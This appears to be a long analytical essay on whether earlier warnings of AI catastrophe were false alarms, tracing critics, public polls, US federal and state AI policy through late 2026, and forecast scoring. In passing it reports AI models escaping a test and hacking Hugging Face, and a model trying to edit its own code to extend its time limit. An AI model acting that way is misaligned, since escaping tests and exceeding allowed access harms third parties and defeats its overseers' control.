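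That is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell a product. It is weaker evidence for Hubinger's number, because the survey question included outcomes short of extinction and Alexander mentions no ten-year limit. It also doesn't refute Serazio, who accepts that the risks may be real but thinks the warnings work as advertising even if nobody intends them to.

This objection doesn't fit Coxon well. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He may, however, hold shares in OpenAI, where he had worked for longer. Marcus accepts that the warners are sincere, but thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each new alarm with more money. The timing fits, although investors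 may also have been responding to the companies' fast-growing revenue.

### The charge of not meaning it

Other critics compared the warnings with the warners' own work. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport was less shocked by Coxon than by the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed. Newport wrote that Anthropic's staff were describing a weapon of mass destruction and had declared "no interest in stopping". The posts he quotes contain no such declaration, although the employees who wrote them did keep their jobs.

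The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes the same comparison for the company as a whole. In January 2026 Amodei warned of a serious challenge to civilisation, and in February Anthropic dropped a safety commitment that had not depended on what its rivals did. The Next Web sees this as a trap more than as hypocrisy, because everybody involved seems to believe in the danger but thinks that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful competitor.

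Inconsistent behaviour is some evidence about what people believe, but much weaker evidence about whether they are right. A doctor who smokes can still be correct about lung cancer. The objection doesn't apply to Coxon, who resigned and said he was leaving the industry.

Even if every earlier warning had come true on schedule, critics could still point out that AI companies gain from seeming powerful and that their employees are building the thing they fear. Being early counts against a warner only when critics argue that the previous predictions failed.

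### Which predictions failed

Plenty of critics did hold earlier episodes against later warnings. The subheading of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) says of people who work in AI that "most of their predictions have been wrong". Philip Ball, a science writer, thinks Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, but complains that nobody asked Hubinger where his number came from.

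Jones lists predictions by technology executives. Bill Gates promised in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. Mark Zuckerberg said that people would soon work and shop in the Metaverse, his company's virtual world, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These predictions have failed or are failing, but they were promises rather than warnings, and other people made them about other technologies. They are a reason to distrust technology executives in general, but they don't show a record of false alarms about AI.

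Jones also writes that the industry has been calling unimaginable risks imminent for years, and links to a news story about the extinction statement of May 2023, in which AI scientists and executives called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The statement is one sentence long and doesn't say that anything is imminent. The other warnings from 2023 that critics brought up, or could have, look like this:

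| Warning from 2023 | What it said | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March | AI poses "profound risks"; pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | None | Still open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning | AI may be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Not yet due |
| Extinction statement, May | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | None | Still open |
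| A former OpenAI engineer, as Newport remembers it | OpenAI is months away from runaway self-improvement | About 2024 | Failed |

Only the last episode is a clear false alarm, and Newport tells it from memory without naming the engineer. Neither he nor Jones mentions GPT-2 or *AI 2027*, which would have been better examples. Jones counts AI-built bioweapons among the serious risks, so he hasn't dismissed the subject of Amodei's warning.

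At the end of 2024, an AI safety advocate who was tired of hearing that the movement had cried wolf asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false. Nobody supplied one. The request was not a systematic survey, since fewer than 10,000 people saw it and most of the advocate's followers were sympathetic. But the accusation was common by then, and anyone with a good example had good reason to post it.

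The closest thing to a false alarm was a 2023 policy proposal from The Future Society, a non-profit. The group classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations as able to threaten humanity's existence if their goals were badly wrong, and wanted developers to withdraw any they couldn't prove trustworthy. Meta had already released Llama 2, which was above the lower limit, for anyone to download, and no disaster followed.

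Defenders of such proposals rightly say, following the cost-loss rule, that asking for a precaution isn't the same as predicting a disaster without it. But somebody who wants the whole industry to stop at GPT-4 is at least saying that the next models might be too dangerous to build. Developers have since built several generations of models, which have caused nothing close to an extinction. The people who signed the letter should be somewhat less worried about models of that size than they were, and listeners can fairly ask whether they are.

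The defence is also a bit too convenient, because most of these warnings have avoided failing only by not setting a date. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), and 75 years later that could still happen. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei took more of a risk by giving a time frame. ABC News reports that he said AI agents working in large numbers could gain the ability to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027, if developers didn't put more time into safeguards. Like his warning about biology, this one is about an ability and depends on what companies do, so people will probably still argue about whether it came true.

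### A century of doomsdays

A broader version of the argument draws on earlier panics about things other than AI. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and places it at the end of a series of scares that all proved wrong. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought the planet couldn't sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds nuclear war, pollution and global warming, and concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses greatly exceeds the supply. It also accepts that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

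Some of these examples are weaker evidence against later warnings than they seem. Fear of famine was one reason governments and foundations paid to breed better wheat and rice, so it may have helped avert the famine. Nuclear war is still possible. And as Rode said of climate forecasts, if an apocalypse had happened, nobody would be left to record it.

But if the list is sound, twenty technologies have each raised serious fears of the end of the world without causing it. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n false alarms it gives 1/(n + 2), which for the twenty-first technology is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. After a hundred false alarms it would be about 1%. These estimates lean high, because the rule starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A long run of false alarms is therefore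 a decent reason to doubt a figure above 10%, but a poor reason to dismiss the idea altogether, since even a 1% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of precaution.

The count also depends on which episodes belong on the list. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, and one man in Hawaii sued to stop it. Physicists examined the idea and almost all agreed that it was wrong. With AI, a large share of the relevant experts think the danger is real. Few past cases are like that, and the closest, probably nuclear war, should not reassure anyone.

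### The Lemoine effect

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. People ridiculed him, and Google fired him the next month. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat his story as an example of a general pattern, in which the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early. Everyone else dismisses it, correctly, because the technology isn't advanced enough yet. When the technology improves, the question is hard to raise again because people have learned that only cranks ask it.

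If earlier episodes are often held against later warnings, that is the worst consequence of warning early, because it would undermine other people's warnings, most of all just as the danger became real. It would also discourage experts who fear looking foolish from giving warnings, and Caviola and colleagues found that fear among machine learning researchers.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the pattern with examples, not measurements. Anthropic and OpenAI instructed later models to treat their own consciousness as an open question, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as suppressing a symptom instead of investigating it. But a company might give that instruction simply because a chatbot that claims to have feelings upsets its customers, and nothing connects the instruction to Lemoine.

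Serious people took up Lemoine's question within two years of the ridicule, which counts against a strong version of the effect. In 2023 nineteen scientists and philosophers, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published a list of features to look for when judging whether an AI system might be conscious. In 2024 Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of its models. Perhaps more people would have taken up the question without Lemoine, or perhaps his story brought it to the attention of those who did.

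Warnings of extinction don't fit the pattern well either. Yudkowsky and Soares list small incidents that the world ignored, such as a model that tried to edit its own code to give itself more time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a much larger incident, in which its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This one was not ignored, and the same month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help slow development down. For some commentators, the old alarms made the new ones easier to take seriously. In *What if Anthropic is Right?*, Siegler (2026) looks back on Lemoine and on "Sydney", the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023, and wonders whether they were "less wrong than just early".

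The effect is also defined so loosely that it fits any outcome. If people ignore a warning, one can blame an earlier alarm that came too soon, and if they listen, one can say the earlier alarm wasn't so bad. To test the effect, researchers would need to pick several AI risks in advance, some with an embarrassing early champion and some without, and see which ones experts were slower to study.

### Who stopped listening

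Even in 2023, some people who took the risk of extinction from AI seriously thought the publicity had come too soon. They reasoned that if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, by 2028 the public would have seen years of useful products and no catastrophe. The politicians who had spoken up would look silly, and would be hardest to reach just as the risk became acute. Others replied that AI would keep producing impressive and unsettling results, so nobody would think the worry had been absurd. The reply has held up better so far, but events haven't really tested the original concern, because it was about what would happen if AI advanced slowly, and it hasn't.

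Polls show no sign that the American public began ignoring warnings about AI. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in late 2022. It jumped to 52% in August 2023, after ChatGPT and the first extinction warnings, and was still 50% in June 2025. The polls can't show how the public reacted to the GPT-2 episode, which came two years before the first survey, or to the changes in *AI 2027*'s dates, which began just after the 2025 survey. They also measure unease about AI in general, which could stay high even if people stopped believing in any particular catastrophe.

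Attitudes to the AI industry hardened in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations. Jan Leike made a nearly identical complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to anger about data centres, which had made people more receptive to criticism of the industry. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about higher electricity prices.

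Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a belief that seems plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's audience is evidence that the public hadn't lost interest after four years of similar warnings, but not that he was right, or even that most people who saw the post believed it.

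Engineers don't seem to have discounted the warnings much either. By September the July letter had more than 1,300 signatures, and two other Anthropic safety researchers had publicly backed Coxon's account. These people chose to sign or post, so they aren't a representative sample of their profession, though the 2024 survey points the same way. Newport says that many computer scientists outside Silicon Valley doubt that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. That doubt is about the technology and would exist even if there had been no earlier false alarms.

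The discounting is easiest to find among commentators. In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. Ball and Jones made similar criticisms in 2026, and both were angry at news reporters for not challenging such warnings enough. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to the Hugging Face hack, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, had noted that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

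It is hard to say how much of this scepticism came from past false alarms. Marcus, for example, had been arguing against the extinction scenario well before September. To show that warnings had lost credibility, one would want to find people who stopped believing them because an earlier one had failed. Jones says this is happening to the public, who no longer know what to believe, but in the only poll he cites, 89% of people supported regulating AI.

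Ball, Newport and Marcus reject the AI companies' prediction of extinction but still want the companies restrained. Ball wants urgent legislation against fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, Newport suggests that Congress should step in, and Marcus has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

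## What governments did, from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 White House accord

How governments treat old warnings matters more than how commentators do, because governments decide whether companies have to act on new ones. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No major lab did. Over the next three and a half years, the US government took up several warnings about AI, dropped most after a change of president, and then took some up again. If earlier false alarms had greatly reduced the warners' influence, officials should have cited them when they rejected a proposal. A few did, but most gave other reasons.

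### Two warnings without dates

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) said that AI systems able to compete with humans "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, take over every job, or "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but gave no date or probability for any of these outcomes. Most of the letter is a list of requests. It called on labs to use a six-month pause to agree on safety rules that independent experts would oversee, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop by themselves. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, outside audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

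More than 27,000 people had signed by early May. They included Gary Marcus, who later argued against predictions of extinction, and Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. So signing didn't commit anyone to a belief in doom. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that the organisers might be wrong about how soon AI would rival people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences would be profound if they were right. This reasoning follows the cost-loss rule, but without numbers. The organisers also expected the work on governance to "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so critics could fairly ask what a six-month pause would achieve. The organisers hoped it would give competing labs a chance to coordinate and politicians a reason to act.

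The extinction statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, followed on 30 May. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date or probability and makes no proposal. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers wanted to open up discussion because people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Caviola and colleagues later measured the same reluctance.

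The organisers caused some of the confusion about what the signatories had claimed. The Center for AI Safety used the phrase "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It was comparing the size of the dangers, whereas the signatories had compared the priority they deserve. A reader who saw only the headline would reasonably think that hundreds of scientists had estimated the risk. In the text below it, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, was more careful, saying that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place" and that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19.

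Governments took many steps on AI in the months after these two statements. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list a US executive order, new European Union rules for general-purpose AI, summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and safety institutes in at least half a dozen places. They attribute these steps to the launch of ChatGPT, which had raised awareness of what AI could do. Politicians who had used a chatbot could see for themselves that something had changed, so nobody can say how much the two statements added. But OpenAI's reputation for having exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 didn't stop governments from acting.

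### Limits on training compute

To turn "more powerful than GPT-4" into a rule, a regulator needs a way to measure a model's power before anyone has built it. Most proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because more compute has usually produced a more capable model. Large amounts of compute also require many specialised chips, which governments can find and count because they come from a small number of suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 21 trillion trillion.

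Advocates of international treaties have proposed much lower compute limits than most legislators have. The lowest that Scholefield and colleagues found is one 21,000th of GPT-4's compute, in a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Tolga Bilge, the campaign group PauseAI, and Robert Trager and his co-authors suggested limits between that figure and GPT-4's compute.

| Proposal or law | Threshold (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 | What happens above the threshold |
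|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1/21,000 | Regulation; above 10²⁴, only a joint international lab may train models |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 1/210 | Only a joint international lab may train models, and nobody may above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and co-authors | 10²⁴ | 1/21 | Regulation |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | About half | No training unless the developer can guarantee safety |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | About half | Extra duties for the developer |
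| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Almost 5 times | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Almost 5 times | Compulsory safeguards, and liability for some harms |

PauseAI (2024) wanted to halt the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but GPT-4 itself exceeded the compute limit it proposed. It also suggested that an international agency should approve every new model above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters, which is smaller than GPT-2's 1.5 billion. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and none of them had caused a catastrophe.

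The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, also proposed rules to the US government that would have applied to models trained with about 10²³ operations or more, roughly the scale of GPT-3. In practice, those rules would have stopped Meta from publishing Llama 2. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, wanted the government to block Llama 2. He thought the model was more likely to cause over $1 billion of damage than under $1 million. No damage near a billion dollars has come to light. Of the warnings in this debate, his comes closest to a definite claim that turned out wrong, although he set no deadline.

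PauseAI and the European Union chose the same training threshold, but PauseAI wanted to ban training above it and the EU wanted more reporting. Under the cost-loss rule, justifying a ban takes a much higher probability of harm than justifying a request for reports. A ban at the level of GPT-4 would have kept people from doing nearly everything they have since done with better models, and so far no one can point to a catastrophe it would have prevented.

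Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody knows where the danger begins, so waiting for the danger point to set a limit will be too late. That is a decent argument for stopping just above the best existing model for a while, but a poor one for limits of 10²¹ or 10²³ operations, which covered models people were already using safely. Article IV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still exempts only training runs below 10²² operations from oversight.

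Drafters may have a good reason to leave a compute threshold unchanged, because there are arguments for both lowering and raising it. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a threshold that was safe one year may be too high the next. But compute budgets are also growing, and Epoch AI points out that regulators will face a large number of qualifying models unless they raise the threshold over time. The EU, the White House and California's legislature all left later revisions to an agency.

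Some people in the AI safety movement think the low thresholds did lasting political damage. They say the attempt to restrict open models turned some libertarians against all AI regulation and gave "effective accelerationists" (a loose online group who want AI to develop faster) an enemy to organise against. This is plausible, but it is based on a few people's impressions. Investors and libertarians had other reasons to oppose regulation, and nobody has shown how many would have stayed neutral if the proposals had been milder.

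President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 set the first such threshold in American policy, requiring companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of safety tests, including whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or replicate itself. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so officials had taken warnings about biology seriously enough to write a separate rule.

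The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the reporting threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations. The order did not ban any models. None of the models that Epoch AI places above the threshold came out before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there was little time to learn whether the reports were useful.

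### Why California's governor vetoed SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature went further by passing Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would have required developers of these models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm, such as a major cyberattack or help with weapons of mass destruction, and they could have been held liable if they didn't.

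The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. Wiener then weakened it on the industry's advice, removing a proposed state office and a penalty for perjury. Bustamante reports in a legal newsletter that it passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate again 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating AI models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting or for something trivial, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

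In his veto message, Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. The message does not refer to any failed prediction. On its face, the veto was a dispute over how to act on a warning that both sides believed.

Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that the bill faced strong opposition in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. Newsom noted near the start of his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Lobbying explains the veto at least as well as his argument that the bill left out small models, since he could have signed it and asked for a second bill to cover them.

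In his message, Newsom praised efforts against "demonstrable risks" and bills about "specific, known risks". A danger that hasn't appeared yet doesn't meet that standard, so anyone who warns about it early faces an obstacle even if they have never raised a false alarm.

The review by Scholefield and colleagues describes two proposals for dealing with it. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests with results clear enough to persuade politicians and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to prove that a model is safe, rather than requiring others to prove it dangerous. Both proposals have a serious weakness. The 2025 laboratory trial was close to what Righetti described, but its results came out after companies had released newer models. No existing test can prove that a model is safe, as Britain's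 AISI has acknowledged, so Miotti and Wasil's rule would amount to a ban for now.

### The turn of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party had promised this in its platform the previous summer, complaining that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The promise didn't depend on how any warning about AI had turned out.

Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been called the AI Safety Summit, but the French renamed theirs the AI Action Summit. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He told the audience that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories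 (The Washington Times, 2025).

JD Vance warned that too much regulation could cripple the AI industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He also suggested that when a large company asks for safety rules, people should check whether the rules mainly protect the company. Critics had made the same complaint about OpenAI's motives in 2019.

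Vance refused to sign the Paris summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported. Britain didn't sign either, but its government complained that the statement did too little about national security, whereas the US government thought the other countries worried too much.

That August, David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his post in full and endorsed it in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks said the doomers had expected one leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he argued, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and each model was developing its own strengths.

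The same month, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and "effectively proven wrong". He cited OpenAI's new model GPT-5, which had disappointed many people. These two posts are the clearest documented case of officials holding failed predictions against people who warn about AI.

Sacks was partly right, since the leading company had a smaller lead over its rivals than *AI 2027* predicted. But in that scenario, AI doesn't begin to improve itself dramatically until 2027. Sacks named no forecaster whose date had passed, and one disappointing product is weak evidence about a forecast for two years later. He did add that the situation "could change". METR's later estimate of faster progress inside Anthropic suggests that his verdict was premature.

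The posts also can't explain the policy, because the policy came first. By August, Trump had already revoked the order and Vance had already spoken in Paris. Failed predictions gave officials a new argument for a position they already held. The predictions may still have had a small effect, for instance by making it easier to dismiss a senator's concerns, but that is speculation. Evidence of a larger effect would be an official who supported binding rules in 2023 and gave them up because the danger hadn't appeared, and nobody seems to have found one.

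Sacks also changed his argument. In November he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he called a network of billionaires running a $1 billion campaign, according to Fortune (2025). In January he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported. Rivalry with China is the reason the administration has given most consistently. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by citing American leadership and "dominance across many domains".

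### Two states that legislated anyway

That order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, because two large states had been moving to regulate AI. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same kind of threshold he had criticised in 2024, so his objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive.

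SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Large developers have to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law does not include the earlier bill's liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it.

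The evidence had changed as well. Newsom had asked for evidence, and after the veto he sought advice from a group of academics. In June 2025 they reported growing evidence that AI could help novices with biological and other weapons. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for that reason a month earlier. Both changes fit the cost-loss rule, since the evidence raised the probability of harm and the new bill lowered the cost of the precaution. It is hard to tell which mattered more to Newsom, but the industry's softer opposition suggests that it was the cost.

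New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's order, once legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

These laws would be hard to explain if the people who gave the warnings had lost all credibility. Both are specifically about catastrophes from the most advanced models, as the 2023 warnings were. But both are mild enough that a legislator who thought the danger quite unlikely could still have voted for them, so they show that lawmakers took the warnings seriously but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

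### A voluntary test for hacking ability

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, Trump signed an executive order about dangerous models. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to an advanced model 30 days before its release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes growing fears of catastrophic cyberattacks as one of the pressures behind the order.

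The order, number 14409, uses a different method from Biden's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies will use secret tests to measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the order's text in the Federal Register. This answers Newsom's complaint about size, because a model would qualify based on its hacking ability, however large or small it is. But a company can find out how much compute it will use before training begins, whereas it learns the result of a hacking test only once the model exists.

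Participation is voluntary. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of access, and Trump put off a planned signing two weeks before he signed the shorter version. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the order was reportedly watered down after lobbying, and also mentions a fear of losing America's advantage over China. Neither reason concerns the record of past warnings.

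Later in June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Officials had put Anthropic's newest models under export controls two weeks earlier, so government action now affected both companies. Chatham House concludes that Washington was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it wouldn't.

This is the strongest evidence that earlier episodes did limited damage. The administration had mocked the doomers in August 2025, but less than a year later it acted on a company's announcement that its own model was too dangerous to release. The same kind of announcement had made OpenAI a stock example of hype. Personnel may be part of the explanation, since Sacks had left his post by early June, when Fortune was calling him a former AI czar. The kind of warning probably mattered more, because officials could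 test a model's hacking ability themselves and didn't have to trust Anthropic's word or record, while they had no such test for a claim about extinction.

### From "hoax" to accord in fifteen days

Trump's first response to the extinction warnings of September 2026 was hostile. On 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). He was accusing the people who gave the warnings of deceit, not of warning too early, and he could have done so even if nobody had made predictions about AI before.

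On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026).

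Trump could still think that talk of human extinction was a fraud and want companies to stop their models from breaking into banks. He also had visible incidents to react to, since OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in July, and AI-assisted attacks had begun to rise in September. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and voters were angry about data centres. The companies had a reason to sign too, because voluntary commitments can make a binding law seem less urgent. These explanations all fit the dates, and more than one could be true. If past false alarms discouraged action, they didn't prevent the accord, though they could have helped to keep it voluntary.

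Trump's later remarks suggest a limit to the regulation he would accept. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). His condition for guardrails concerned China, as it had in the orders and speeches of 2025. Even someone who believed every warning could avoid strict rules for fear of falling behind.

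The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

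The 2023 letter called for independent audits, and three and a half years later the White House accord provides a version of them. The letter also called for safety rules strict enough to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and for a moratorium if labs wouldn't pause. The accord falls far short of both. It is voluntary and companies hire their own auditors, so a company can replace its auditor or leave the agreement.

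The elections on 3 November may change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. It describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters believe they can already see most of these harms, so candidates can campaign on them without asking anyone to trust a forecast.

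Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. If many voters had come to think safety advocates were raising false alarms, the advocates' support should have hurt candidates, and there is no sign that it did. But because AI decided so few races, the results are weak evidence of what voters think of any particular warning. Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely than it was a year ago, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

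## Scoring forecasts by warners and by sceptics

David Sacks wrote in August 2025 that the doomers had been wrong, but he didn't compare their forecasts with anyone else's. Everyone who makes predictions about AI gets some of them wrong, so a fair test compares the accuracy of warners and sceptics. That requires questions both groups have answered with numbers, and a rule for scoring the answers.

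### Wrong four times out of five

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose five comparable technologies might each cause some harm, and one of them does. A warner gave each a 20% chance of causing it, and a sceptic gave each 1%.

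| Forecaster | Squared error in the one case with harm | Squared error in each of the four cases without | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner (20%) | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.2² = 0.04 | (0.64 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.16 |
| Sceptic (1%) | 0.99² = 0.9801 | 0.01² = 0.0001 | (0.9801 + 0.0004) / 5 = 0.196 |

The warner is the better forecaster overall, even though four of the five events they warned about did not happen. The sceptic's forecasts were almost perfect for those four, but the penalty for missing the fifth outweighed that advantage.

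The warner scores better only if harm occurs in more than 10.5% of cases, the midpoint between the two estimates. If harm occurred in one case in ten, the sceptic would be slightly ahead. Even if the warner's 20% estimate is exactly right, there is a 33% chance that none of the five technologies causes harm, in which case the sceptic would score much better. A warner who had said 90% each time would have scored 0.65, far worse than either forecaster.

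Five cases are too few to tell whether warners or sceptics forecast better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used Brier scores on 464 questions to compare language models with people. Nobody has a similarly long list of possible AI catastrophes with known outcomes.

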